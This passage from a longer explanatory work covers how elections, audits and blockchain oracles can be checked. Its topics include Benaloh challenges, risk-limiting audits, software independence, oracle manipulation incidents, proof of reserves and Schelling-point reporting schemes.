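Both research teams told participants to verify, so their results show how many people can do it. Fewer would probably do it in a real election. Kulyk and colleagues cite a survey in which 31.4% of voters said they had used the challenge in the elections of an association of cryptography researchers, who are not typical voters. They also report that 4% of online voters in Estonia used a similar check, one that doesn't require discarding the vote. In a national election, 4% would be more than enough if those voters were a random sample and acted on what they found.

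### Proving that the machine was wrong

In the Ann Arbor study, 6.6% of unprompted participants reported an error, and by the formula that rate would also be plenty. If real voters did the same, someone who altered 100 printouts would have only about a 0.1% chance of causing no complaints. But a complaint doesn't prove that the machine changed the vote, because the poll worker didn't see what the voter pressed, and the voter could be mistaken or lying. Some voters also doubt themselves. In the exit survey, 44 participants mentioned a change, and five of them thought it might have been their own mistake.

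Officials have to decide how many complaints should worry them. Bernhard and colleagues consider a race with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. An attacker needs about five successful switches per polling place to change the result. If voters correct 20% of altered printouts, the attacker has to alter slightly more than six per polling place, which causes an average of 1.25 complaints. If voters correct 80%, the attacker has to alter 25, which causes 20 complaints. If they correct 6.6%, the same calculation gives about one complaint for every three polling places, which officials could easily attribute to voter error.

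The Benaloh challenge sometimes produces better evidence. Suppose Ana chose Adams, the machine encrypted a vote for Baker, and she challenges the ballot. If the machine prints "Adams" when it opens the ballot, the encryption won't match the printed vote, and anyone can find the fault by redoing the calculation. If it prints "Baker", the encryption will match. Ana will know the machine changed her vote, but a poll worker may conclude that she pressed the wrong button. A competent attacker would therefore program the machine to print "Baker".

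Voters can also make false accusations to discredit an election, perhaps with forged receipts. Benaloh and colleagues explain that a digital signature on each receipt makes forgery much harder. However, a tampered machine could put invalid signatures on the receipts for votes it was going to drop, so voters need a way to check the signature before they leave. The researchers also suggest testing randomly chosen machines in public with dummy votes. Because these votes don't need to be secret, observers can film everything the testers press, and the recording would settle any dispute about whether a tester chose Adams or Baker.

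When people vote from home, a device that alters their vote could also intercept their complaint. Hilt, Mack and colleagues, in *Implementing and Evaluating the Usability of Reliable Voter Complaints*, mailed voters a code for filing a complaint and a second code that the real authorities would send back. In a study with 150 participants, 73% of those who noticed a simulated attack used the system correctly, while the rest would have sent their complaint to the attacker.

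An attacker may also hide the check. Hilt, Mack and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Checks but Doesn't Alert*, describe an earlier experiment in which voters used a second device to inspect a vote they had already cast. When the system altered the vote, 96% of participants noticed, but only 24% noticed when it left out the verification step. In their own study of 437 people, a step-by-step guide made participants significantly better at noticing the missing step and more likely to report either kind of attack.

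### A scheme that voters can check without software

Most people need software to check an opened ballot. They can choose which program to use, but few could inspect it, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (Gat, 2026) proposes a scheme that voters could check by reading and doing simple arithmetic.

In the booth, a transparent lottery machine draws a long number for Ana. The voting machine scans the number, and she chooses Adams. The voting machine marks a paper ballot and prints a receipt that lists every candidate with a number beside each name. Ana's number should be next to Adams. The other numbers belong to earlier voters who chose those candidates, so the receipt alone doesn't show which vote is hers. She compares the receipt with the lottery balls, checks the paper ballot and puts the ballot in a sealed box.

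After the election, officials publish every number with the candidate its voter chose. Ana can look up her own number, and anyone can count the votes. So that people can count by hand, officials also divide the list into groups of around 5,000 votes, whose totals add up to the national result. The paper ballots allow a separate audit.

Unlike the Benaloh challenge, this lets Ana check the vote that counts. Her receipt is also better evidence in a dispute. Every pair on it corresponds to a recorded vote, so whichever candidate she chose, a pair missing from the published list means something has gone wrong. Officials can then count the paper ballots. If the machine makes a mistake in the booth, she still can't prove what she pressed, but she can cancel the vote and try again with an official watching.

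The scheme gives voters less privacy. Someone with access to the system's records could work out Ana's vote from her receipt. Because she sees her number before she votes, someone could also order her to vote for Adams if the number is even and Baker if it is odd. Gat accepts imperfect protection against coercion in exchange for a simpler system.

Gat also considers an attacker who controls the election system and every voter's phone and computer. The attacker wants to switch 200,000 of 10 million votes and knows of 100,000 that it can change safely. It has to pick the other 100,000 blindly from 5 million, so a careful voter who checks a printed list from an independent computer has a 2% chance of finding their vote changed. With 1,000 such voters, there is a 99.5% chance that at least ten find a change. Requiring ten partly allows for officials who would dismiss one complaint.

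Gat expects a simple method to persuade more people to check, but has not tested the scheme on voters. The ballot-marking studies give reason for doubt, because most participants failed to catch errors written in plain words.

### What random challenges depend on

The test works only if someone knows the true value. Ana knows whom she chose, and an observer can make up a vote and check whether the machine encrypts it correctly. An outsider who reads Larkfield's compute report doesn't know the true figure.

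The machine must also commit to an answer before anyone chooses what to test, and its software must be unable to predict that choice. An average challenge rate of 1% doesn't protect voters if the software can predict that they will never challenge. If it could identify half of 100,000 voters this way, it could alter 50,000 votes without risk of being caught. Voting from home makes prediction easier, because the software can detect that the same person is trying again. Kulyk and colleagues warn that if people never challenge more than once, an attacker can wait for the first challenge and then alter the next ballot.

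Finally, enough people have to use the challenge, and officials have to act on what they find. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* therefore distinguishes between an election that people could verify and one that they did verify. If 1% of voters challenge a ballot but only half of them would notice an error and persuade officials to investigate, the effective rate is 0.5%. An attacker who alters 300 ballots then has a 22% chance of going undetected, compared with 5% if every challenger would notice the error and get it investigated. Officials and observers can partly compensate by opening test ballots of their own throughout the day.

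## Checking an electronic count against paper ballots

A voter who challenges a voting machine tests it during the election. If voters used paper ballots, officials can also check the count afterward. A scanner may miscount because of a bug, a wrong setting or deliberate tampering, but people can still read the paper ballots it scanned.

### Software independence

*On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) named the property that paper ballots provide. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected software fault, whether accidental or deliberate, cannot undetectably change the outcome. The published version (Rivest, 2008) suggests testing for this by imagining that you can secretly replace any of the voting software with your own. If you could then change who wins without being detected, the system is not software-independent. A touchscreen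 machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test because there is nothing to compare its total with. A scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because a hand count would expose a false total.

Rivest considers it effectively impossible to find every error in a large program, so his maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system." Officials could confirm that a machine is running the certified program, but that program could still miscount.

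A voting system is strongly software-independent if officials can detect a wrong outcome and correct it without rerunning the election. If they can detect the error but can't recover the right result, the system is only weakly software-independent. Well-kept paper ballots make a system strongly software-independent because a hand count can replace the scanner's total.

Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, found several gaps in the definition of software independence. Read literally, it would accept a system whose auditors reject every result, even correct ones. It also doesn't specify who must be able to detect a fault. In one of their examples, a trusted official counts the paper ballots in private and raises the alarm if the scanner's total is different. This system qualifies because an honest official would detect any software fault that changed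 the total, but a dishonest official could announce any result.

The word "undetectable" also covers too few faults. If software altered 2% of the scans and auditors compared one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan, they would have a 2% chance of noticing, which is enough to make the fault detectable in principle. Jamroga and colleagues therefore define software independence relative to a particular set of legal and affordable audits. These audits must pass correct results and have some minimum probability of catching wrong ones, even if the attacker knows the auditors' procedure but not their random choices.

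Bernhard and colleagues point out in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* that the definition also rules out trusting the software without saying what to trust instead. The broader idea of an evidence-based election addresses this by requiring officials to find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence that they did, or admit that they can't.

### The steps of a risk-limiting audit

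A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of sampled ballots that caps the chance of letting a wrong result stand at a level called the risk limit. If the limit is 5% and the reported winner actually lost, there is at least a 95% chance that the auditors will count every ballot and correct the result. This doesn't mean that an audited result has a 5% chance of being wrong, because that chance, like the regulator's confidence in a logged report, also depends on how likely a wrong result was to begin with.

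Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, explain the procedure:

1. Officials prepare a ballot manifest, an inventory that lists every batch of ballots and the number in each. In one example, three batches contain 230, 312 and 280 ballots, or 822 in all.
2. Several people roll dice in public to produce a starting number, called the seed. A published program turns the seed into a list of random numbers from 1 to 822.
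3. Auditors use the manifest to find the ballots with those numbers. Ballot 254, for example, is the 24th ballot in the second batch.
4. They read each sampled ballot by eye.
5. They apply a stopping rule that they chose in advance. If the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, the audit ends.
6. If it isn't, they draw more ballots, and they may eventually count all of them. A full hand count replaces the reported result.

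Anyone who knows the seed can rerun the program and confirm that the auditors pulled the right ballots. Several people contribute to the seed, so one honest participant is enough to prevent the others from rigging it. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) adds that observers must be able to see every audited ballot to check how the auditors interpreted it.

### How many ballots auditors need

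In a ballot-polling audit, auditors need to know only the reported result. They draw ballots and see whether the reported winner is ahead in the sample. The best-known stopping rule comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*. For a race between two candidates, let *s* be the winner's reported share of the valid votes and α the risk limit. The auditors start with *T* = 1 and update it after each valid vote:

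- If the vote is for the reported winner, multiply *T* by 2*s*.
- If the vote is for the loser, multiply *T* by 2(1 − *s*).
- Stop when *T* reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk limit.

Suppose the scanners' count shows Adams beating Baker 55% to 45%. Each Adams ballot multiplies *T* by 1.10, and each Baker ballot multiplies it by 0.90. If the auditors draw 600 ballots, 330 for Adams and 270 for Baker, *T* is about 20.2 and they can stop.

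To see why this limits the risk, suppose the race was really a tie. Each ballot is equally likely to multiply *T* by 1.10 or by 0.90, so the average value of *T* stays at 1. Because *T* is also never negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the auditors continue. If Adams actually lost, the chance is even smaller. The auditors can therefore check *T* after every ballot without raising the risk above 5%.

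In a ballot-comparison audit, the voting system must provide its reading of every individual ballot. Auditors first confirm that these readings add up to the reported totals, then compare a random sample with the paper. Changing one Baker vote to an Adams vote shifts the margin by two votes. If the reported margin is a fraction *m* of the ballots and the outcome is wrong, the system must therefore have misread at least *m*/2 of them. The chance that *n* randomly drawn ballots include none of the misread ones is at most:

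P(miss) = (1 − *m*/2)^*n*

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 6/*m*, or 300 ballots for a 2% margin. The rule Lindeman and Stark use allows for occasional harmless errors, which makes the sample slightly larger. At a 5% risk limit, the rule lets auditors stop after about 6.23/*m* ballots if they find no discrepancies.

| Reported result | Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
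| 55% to 45% | 10% | About 600 | 63 |
| 51% to 49% | 2% | About 15,000 | 312 |

The polling figures are averages that assume the reported shares are correct, and the comparison figures assume no discrepancies. When the margin is one-fifth as large, polling takes 25 times as many ballots and comparison takes five times as many. In a comparison audit, finding one ballot that the system counted for the winner instead of the loser would add about 70 ballots to the sample at a 10% margin and 350 at a 2% margin.

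The number of ballots an audit needs to check depends little on the size of the electorate, unless the electorate is small. Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the 13.7 million ballots that Californians cast in 2008. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a polling audit with a 10% risk limit could have confirmed that result by checking roughly 97 ballots.

Merced County, California, used a comparison audit in November 2011, although its voting system couldn't report how it had read individual ballots. The county made digital images of all 7,120 ballots, and a doctoral student wrote software to interpret them. The software found the same winners as the official count, so confirming its result would also confirm the official one. The county posted the software's readings online before the audit, so anyone could check that they didn't change. Four people then contributed two digits each to the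 seed. The auditors drew 198 ballots, and every one matched the software's reading.

Statewide audits can take far more work. In Georgia's 2022 audit, election workers tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards by hand, compared with an expected 103,000 or so, according to Stark (2023). The state compared batches of ballots rather than individual ones, so workers had to count every card in each batch they drew. Stark calculates that the audit would have required about 1,300 cards with a newer method, which lets auditors sample individual cards even where the system reports only batch totals.

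### When the paper is wrong or incomplete

In all these calculations, a "correct" outcome means the one that a perfect hand count of the paper would show. If someone replaced 2,000 Adams ballots with Baker ballots before the scanners counted them, the electronic count and the audit would both show the wrong winner, and a larger sample wouldn't reveal the swap.

Auditors therefore also need a compliance audit, which checks whether the ballots in storage are the ones that voters cast. Lindeman and Stark write that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Auditors compare the number of ballots in the manifest with the number in the reported results, and count the ballots in the batches they sample. They also review the records of who had custody of each box.

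Jamroga and colleagues describe one such check, in which auditors compare a box's seal with a photograph from the polling place before opening the box. If someone has disturbed the seal, the auditors interview everyone who had custody of the box, examine every ballot for tampering, and compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in. That last comparison needs a trustworthy record of sign-ins. Rivest argues that if polling places sign voters in electronically and keep no paper copy, officials have to trust the sign-in software for the number of ballots there should be.

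Sometimes officials know that ballots are missing but can't make up for the loss. Almost 1,400 Senate ballots went missing in Western Australia after the 2013 federal election. The loss led to a special election several months later (Eldridge, 2018, *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections*).

Officials may have paper ballots without protecting or using them well. About three-quarters of American voters used systems with a paper record in the 2016 presidential election, but Bernhard and colleagues concluded the following year that no state had adequate rules for preserving that paper and showing that it was intact.

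### Ballots that a machine prints

Ballot-marking devices create a harder problem, because they can print the wrong vote on the paper itself. Suppose 51,000 people choose Adams and 49,000 choose Baker, but tampered devices print Baker's name on 1,500 of the ballots meant for Adams. Baker now wins on paper by 50,500 to 49,500. A full hand count would confirm the wrong winner, even though the boxes are sealed and the number of ballots matches the number of voters.

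Only voters could notice if a ballot-marking device printed the wrong choice. In 2008, Rivest classified these devices as software-independent on the assumption that enough voters would catch errors, and suggested more voter education if that proved false. In *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (2018), he still called the device "just a 'fancy pencil'" and treated printed ballots as verified even if some voters barely looked at them. Jamroga and colleagues, including Philip Stark, disagree. They group ballot-marking devices with paperless machines as systems that require blind confidence in the software, and cite evidence that voters rarely check printouts.

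The experiments on voters support the critics. In the Ann Arbor study, only about 7% of unprompted participants reported the altered race. At that rate, the 1,500 altered ballots would produce roughly 110 complaints among 100,000 voters, none of which would prove a machine was at fault. In Georgia, most people who voted in person in 2022 used ballot-marking devices, so the state's large hand count could confirm what the machines had printed but not what those voters had selected.

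The devices do help people with disabilities who can't easily mark paper by hand. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* includes a compromise in which some voting devices offer strong protection against undetectable errors and others are less protected but more accessible. If only 2% of voters used the less protected devices, an attacker who controlled all of them could change at most 2% of the votes, though that could still decide a close race.

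### Why a blockchain can't replace the paper

Some companies have proposed letting people vote by phone and storing the votes on a blockchain, a shared log that many computers maintain so that no single operator can rewrite it. *Going from bad to worse* (Park, Specter and colleagues, 2021) argues against this and says that "blockchains alone do not provide software independence for vote casting." A blockchain does not protect a vote from being changed before it is recorded. If malicious software on Ana's phone changes her vote from Adams to Baker before sending it, the blockchain will preserve a vote for Baker.

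They also worry about scale. To change a million paper ballots, someone would have to handle them one by one, while a single flaw in a phone's software could expose millions of votes at once. An unpatched Android flaw sold for about $60,000 in 2012. Even if turning it into a working attack cost 100 times as much, $6 million would be small compared with the $768 million spent on one candidate's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2018, West Virginia let military voters overseas use Voatz, a blockchain-based voting app. Researchers later found flaws that would have let attackers change or block votes without anyone noticing.

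Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, replied in *Blockchain voting is overrated among uninformed people but underrated among informed people* (2021). He agrees that blockchains alone provide neither privacy nor protection from coercion, and would add cryptography for both. His best argument is that a public blockchain, which already has many independent participants watching it, could hold the public list of encrypted ballots that end-to-end verifiable voting requires. If a government instead chose 15 organizations to maintain the list, outsiders couldn't tell whether they would secretly collude. Thousands of experts could also write their own software to check the proof that the count was correct. On hacked phones, he argues that computer security has been improving and that a voting app could run on a separate secure chip. He thinks the effort is worthwhile because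 cheaper voting would let people vote much more often.

Buterin's argument about collusion is reasonable, but it concerns votes that have already reached the list. Park and colleagues accept that a blockchain could store the list, though they think ordinary databases would be simpler and more reliable. Educated Guesswork's *Surprise, blockchains won't fix Internet voting* likewise describes this use as possible in theory but of little practical benefit. The main disagreement is about the phone, where Buterin relies on a prediction about future hardware. A safer phone would be less likely to change Ana's vote, but it wouldn't create a second record that could reveal a change. Verifiable voting could let her test the phone, but she might still be unable to prove to anyone else that it had changed a vote.

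### Applying the method to other reports

Hand-marked ballots are a good check on a scanner's count because voters mark them independently of the scanner and before it counts anything. Larkfield's compute report has no independent record to check it against. Sampling Larkfield's training logs wouldn't help, because the company writes those too. A useful second record would have to come from a source Larkfield doesn't control and be made while the chips were running.

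The auditor would also need a full inventory of that record. Election officials can compare the ballot manifest with the number of people who signed in to vote. If Larkfield gave the auditor a list of its training runs that left out the reinforcement learning stage, no random sample from that list would include that stage.

Like a voting machine that may be challenged, Larkfield must also commit to its records without being able to predict which ones the auditor will check. Merced County met this condition by publishing its readings before anyone chose the seed.

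## Bringing outside facts to a blockchain from an identified source

Election auditors can catch a scanner's mistake by reading the paper ballots, but a smart contract has no access to anything outside its own ledger. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money. Suppose an insurance contract pays a farmer if less than 60 millimeters of rain falls in June. The program can confirm that the farmer paid the premium, but not how much it rained. It can't check a bank balance or the price of oil either.

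Blockchain designers chose this limit deliberately. Many computers run each contract, and they all have to reach the same result. If each one looked up the rainfall on a website, some might get a different number or no answer. Contracts therefore use only data that is already on the blockchain or is sent with the current transaction. Clark (2021) explains this in *Toward Scalable Systems for Securities on Blockchains*, in a survey written with Shayan Eskandari and others. An oracle is a service or procedure that puts outside facts on the blockchain. The oracle problem is that the contract can't tell whether those facts are true. Caldarelli and Ornaghi (2025), in *Two thousand years of the oracle problem*, compare it to the ancient Greeks' debates about Delphi and consider it mostly unsolved.

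Clark argues that a blockchain is useful even if people trust an oracle and could let it run the whole insurance scheme, because it is much easier to persuade a respected organization to supply a number than to run a platform. The Associated Press, for example, announced that it would report the result of the 2020 US presidential election on the Ethereum blockchain. Clark adds that users can replace a bad oracle without rebuilding everything else.

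### Wrong, altered or late

An oracle can deliver a bad figure because the source was wrong, someone altered the figure on the way, or it arrived too late. All three have happened to programs that lend or trade cryptocurrency. A lending program holds the borrower's coins as collateral and sells them if their value at the oracle's price no longer covers the loan.

In 2020, the lending service Compound took its prices from a single exchange, Coinbase Pro. That November, a faulty price on the exchange made some loans look too risky, and $89 million of collateral was sold off, according to Clark. The oracle had accurately delivered the price the exchange published. The borrowers' net loss would have been smaller than $89 million, since selling collateral also pays off debt.

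The trading platform Ostium lost $23.75 million in July 2026 because an attacker tampered with price data between the source and the contract. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into the systems that supplied Ostium's prices and disguised false price reports as valid ones. Hydration, another blockchain project, lost about $2.23 million to a forged price update that valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, according to White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*.

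In March 2020, Ethereum was so congested that new prices could not reach MakerDAO, a lending system. By the time they did, the price had moved a long way, and the delay meant that the system suddenly had to sell more collateral than its auctions could handle.

If a source signs and dates each price, a contract can reject altered or outdated prices. Those checks would not have helped Compound, because a signed and dated price from Coinbase Pro would have been just as wrong.

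### Proving what a website sent

Most websites don't sign their data in a way that lets a visitor prove to others where it came from. When a customer checks a bank balance online, the browser and the bank use TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. TLS stops outsiders from altering the page, but the browser and the bank share the secret key that authenticates it. The customer could therefore write a false balance and authenticate it with the same key. TLSNotary, a project that builds tools for this problem, says in *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) that a record of a session someone ran alone is no more convincing than a screenshot.

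Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, solve this by bringing in another party while the connection is open. Suppose Ben wants to prove to a lender that he has more than $10,000 in the bank:

1. Ben's computer connects to the bank, and the lender's computer helps set up the session. Each ends up with only part of the key that authenticates the bank's messages. The bank's server handles it as an ordinary connection.
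2. The two computers jointly prepare Ben's request, without revealing his password to the lender.
3. The bank replies. Ben commits to the encrypted reply, and only then does the lender release its part of the key. Ben couldn't have forged the reply, because he didn't have the whole key when he committed to it.
4. Ben reveals his balance, or he gives the lender a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the balance is above $10,000 without revealing anything else about it.

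The proof also has to show where on the page the number came from. Otherwise, Ben could reveal the "$50,000" next to his credit limit and pass it off as his balance. In tests over a long-distance network, setting up the connection and making the request took about 5 seconds, and generating the proofs took another 3 to 13 seconds.

The lender took part in the session, so it can rely on this proof. A smart contract can't take part, and neither can someone who wants to check the result later. They need a notary to join the session on their behalf and sign a statement about it. The contract then checks only the notary's signature. But Ben and the notary could have invented the whole session together, and TLSNotary points out that no later mathematical check can rule this out. Users can reduce the risk by requiring signatures from several independent notaries, since Ben would then have to corrupt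 enough of them to succeed. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the tool does not solve the oracle problem by itself.

If the notary is honest, a valid proof establishes that a particular website sent particular content, but users still have to trust the website to tell the truth. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server and treat its reply as true. That is reasonable for Ben's balance, because the bank keeps the account and has little reason to lie for him. But if Larkfield posted its false compute total on its own website, a valid proof would show only that the website had sent that number.

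### Chips and sensors that sign what they record

Town Crier, an earlier design, uses a trusted execution environment in place of a notary. This is a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing the program inside. The chip produces an attestation by hashing the program it has loaded and signing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the hash matches the published program. Town Crier's program connects to a website from inside the protected area and signs what it receives.

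The attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded that exact program. Users still have to trust the manufacturer, the program's design and the chip's resistance to attack. Zhang and colleagues, who designed DECO to work without such hardware, cite attacks on Intel's version. They note that querying several chips would protect better against false data but not against leaks, because one compromised chip could expose a user's password.

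A sensor can sign its measurements in a similar way. For the farmer's insurance, it might work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a rain gauge and publishes the matching public key.
2. The gauge measures the rain and signs the result along with the date.
3. An oracle passes the signed reading to the contract, which checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that the reading came from something holding that gauge's key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the gauge was in the farmer's field or that rain could reach it. If the farmer covers the gauge with a tarp or moves it into a shed, it will sign a reading of zero even though it is undamaged and running the right software. Clark describes a related difficulty, known as the stapling problem, with goods that companies track on a blockchain. The ledger can follow a tag perfectly, but it can't show that the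 tag is attached to the right product.

Soil carbon is a more realistic example. Landowners can earn money for storing carbon in their soil, and buyers can't easily check the measurements. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) explains that moisture affects the readings, so a landowner can change them by drying out the site. The oracle then relays "a true reading of an engineered reality."

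Using different kinds of sensors can sometimes expose this. Suppose the soil is 2.0% carbon, but drying it makes one type of sensor read 2.5%. Ten sensors of that type would all read 2.5%, just as they would if the soil really were 2.5% carbon. But if drying raises a second type's reading to only 2.2%, the disagreement shows that something is wrong.

### Taking the median of several feeds

Many oracles collect a figure from several feeds and use the median, the middle value when the figures are sorted. Suppose seven feeds report June's rainfall, and the contract pays the farmer if the median is below 60 millimeters. Someone then corrupts some of the feeds so that they report zero.

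| Feeds | Values in order (mm) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 61, 62, 63, 63, 64, 65, 66 | 63.4 | 63 |
| One false | 0, 61, 62, 63, 63, 64, 65 | 54.0 | 63 |
| Three false | 0, 0, 0, 61, 62, 63, 63 | 35.6 | 61 |
| Four false | 0, 0, 0, 0, 61, 62, 63 | 26.6 | 0 |
| All copy one broken gauge | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the contract uses the mean, one false value is enough to make it pay. The median tolerates three, because at least one honest value is always at or below it and at least one is at or above it. In general, the median of 2*f* + 1 feeds stays within the range of the honest values as long as no more than *f* are false. False feeds can still move it within that range, so three would be enough to trigger a payment if the contract paid out below 62 millimeters instead of 60.

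The median limits what a minority of bad feeds can do, but it doesn't prove how much rain fell. Users have to trust that most feeds are honest and that they don't share a mistake. If each of the seven feeds has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that four or more are wrong is about 0.3%. If all seven copy one weather station that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong median is 10%.

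Feed operators may copy because looking up someone else's answer is easier than finding their own, and because copying keeps them from standing out if the system penalizes outliers. Clark suggests making every operator publish a commitment to its figure before anyone reveals theirs. This stops operators from copying one another's submissions, but they could all still have consulted the same website. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) makes the same point about entire blockchains, arguing that decentralizing the ledger accomplishes little if all the outside information comes from a single source.

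The median of two feeds is their average, so one false value can move it by any amount. Synthetix, a trading platform, averaged two price feeds and lost several million dollars after an attacker inflated one of them a thousandfold.

Something similar happened to Nostra, a lending service, in September 2026. An attacker set up a market for Nostra's own token with so little money in it that a false price was easy to create. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), a quote from that market appears to have entered the oracle, which blended it with a normal quote instead of rejecting it. The resulting price was about 8,306 times the token's real value. The attacker then used tokens worth about $421 to borrow roughly $3.5 million in other currencies. Pragma, which supplied the prices, says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk.

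The false quote came from a real market that the attacker had manipulated, so authenticating its source would not have prevented the loss. Prices are risky to put in an oracle because the person who profits from a false price can often create one by trading. *SoK* (2021), a survey of blockchain-based finance, explains that a price averaged over time costs more to manipulate, since the attacker has to keep the market price distorted for longer. A contract could also reject prices from very small markets.

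Oracle manipulation cost blockchain-based financial services more than $400 million in 2022, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). More than $110 million of that came from one platform, Mango Markets. Some attackers have since turned to flaws in programs' own logic. These flaws now account for 55% of losses in attacks that use flash loans, which borrowers take out and repay within a single transaction, according to *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026). The attack on Nostra didn't need a flash loan.

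### Proof of reserves

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold coins for their customers, who need to know that the coins are still there. After the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, with billions of dollars in customer funds allegedly misused, several others began publishing proofs of reserves. Since the coins are on a public ledger, this looks like a case where a contract or a customer wouldn't need an oracle. A typical proof works as follows:

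1. The exchange shows that it controls certain blockchain addresses, for example by signing a message with their secret keys. Anyone can look up how many coins those addresses hold.
2. It puts its customers' balances in a Merkle tree that adds up the balances as well as combining the hashes. The root then includes the total that the exchange says it owes its customers.
3. Each customer checks an inclusion proof to confirm that their own balance is in the tree.
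4. Anyone can compare the two totals.

An exchange could make the total it owes look smaller by adding fake customers with negative balances. Some exchanges therefore publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that no balance is negative without revealing the balances.

The exchange can also leave out real customers, and only they would notice. As with altered ballots, its chance of escaping detection depends on how many accounts it omits and how many customers check. A dishonest exchange could improve its chances by omitting customers who haven't logged in for years.

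Debts to anyone other than customers are even harder to find. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 1,000 bitcoin but has only 900. It borrows 100 the night before the snapshot and returns them the day after. The ledger correctly shows 1,000 bitcoin at its addresses, and every customer's balance is in the tree but the loan is not, so the exchange appears fully backed. Holloran (2026) notes in *Proof of Reserves* that the tree was never designed to reveal some liabilities.

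In an *Investor Advisory* (2023), staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, called proof-of-reserves reports "inherently limited". Blockworks' *Crypto ‘Proof of Reserves’ Don’t Prove Solvency* adds that when an exchange hires an outside firm to check its reserves, the exchange's executives decide what procedures the firm will follow, so the check may not cover whether the reserves are adequate.

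Binance, a major exchange, published a new proof of reserves after hackers stole billions of dollars from it in October 2026. Binance (2026) said it had set aside more than $6.34 billion of company funds and replaced 90% of the stolen assets, and that ten cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin, were fully backed. It took the snapshot for the proof on October 31 and expected the zero-knowledge proof to take 40 to 50 hours to generate. NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026) reported that Binance announced on November 2 that the proof was complete.

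Customers could then check that Binance had counted their own balances, but could not use the proof to examine the rest of its finances. Binance said it paid for the replacement coins from its treasury and two reserve funds. Nothing in its statement suggests that it borrowed the money, but if it had, the same coins would have been at the same addresses.

Some exchanges now publish these proofs every month. Crypto.com last published one in December 2022, according to *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* (Wise, 2026). More frequent snapshots would make it harder to borrow coins just for the day of a check, but they wouldn't reveal a long-term loan. Evidence of such a loan would be in the exchange's contracts or the lender's accounts, which aren't on the blockchain.

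## Paying reporters to tell the truth

An insurance contract on rainfall can name a gauge in advance as its source of data, but many questions have no such source. To settle a bet on whether two countries agreed to a deal by a certain date, someone has to read the news and decide whether it fits the terms of the bet. Some blockchain projects let anyone take part in that decision, and they pay the people whose answers match the majority's.

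### Why matching might produce the truth

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who can't communicate often manage to make the same choice if one option stands out. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) describes two prisoners who will go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people pick 100000, the only round number on the list. Buterin proposed using this effect to supply facts to blockchains. Reporters would commit to a figure by submitting its hash, then reveal it, and a program would pay everyone whose figure fell in the middle half of those submitted. He reasoned that strangers can easily agree on the truth without talking, but would have to coordinate to agree on a particular lie.

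Two reporters are enough to show the weakness. Suppose Mia and Omar must say whether less than 60 millimeters of rain fell in June, and the true answer is no. Each earns $10 if their answers match.

| | Omar reports "no" (true) | Omar reports "yes" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Mia reports "no" (true) | $10 each | Nothing |
| Mia reports "yes" (false) | Nothing | $10 each |

Mia should give the answer she expects Omar to give, whether that is the truth or "yes" regardless of the truth. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither reporter can gain by changing their answer alone, and both pay the same. If looking up the rainfall costs $2 and the answer is usually "no", Mia and Omar do better by always saying "no" without looking than by checking and reporting honestly.

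### Bribes that cost nothing

An attacker can make the false answer the better choice. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes the computer scientist Andrew Miller's method for doing this. Suppose a large group votes and everyone in the majority earns $10. The attacker promises $11 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

| | You vote for the truth | You vote for the falsehood |
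|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote for the falsehood | Nothing | $10 |

Voting for the falsehood now pays more, however the others vote. If enough voters vote that way, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker must make the promise believable, for example by locking up enough money in a smart contract to pay everyone if the attack fails.

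Deposits make bribery harder. If voters in the minority can lose a $1,000 deposit, the bribe has to exceed $1,010 instead of $10. Buterin also notes that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on its ledger has the same theoretical flaw and has survived, perhaps because enough participants don't simply take the best offer.

Hashing the votes hides them only until voters reveal them. After that, a briber can see how each person voted and therefore whom to pay, which a secret ballot would prevent.

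### How an optimistic oracle settles a question

Holding a vote on every question would be slow. An "optimistic" oracle accepts an answer unless somebody objects. The best-known one, UMA, settles many of the bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. UMA describes the process in its documentation:

1. The market posts a question, with instructions for answering it, a reward and the size of the bond.
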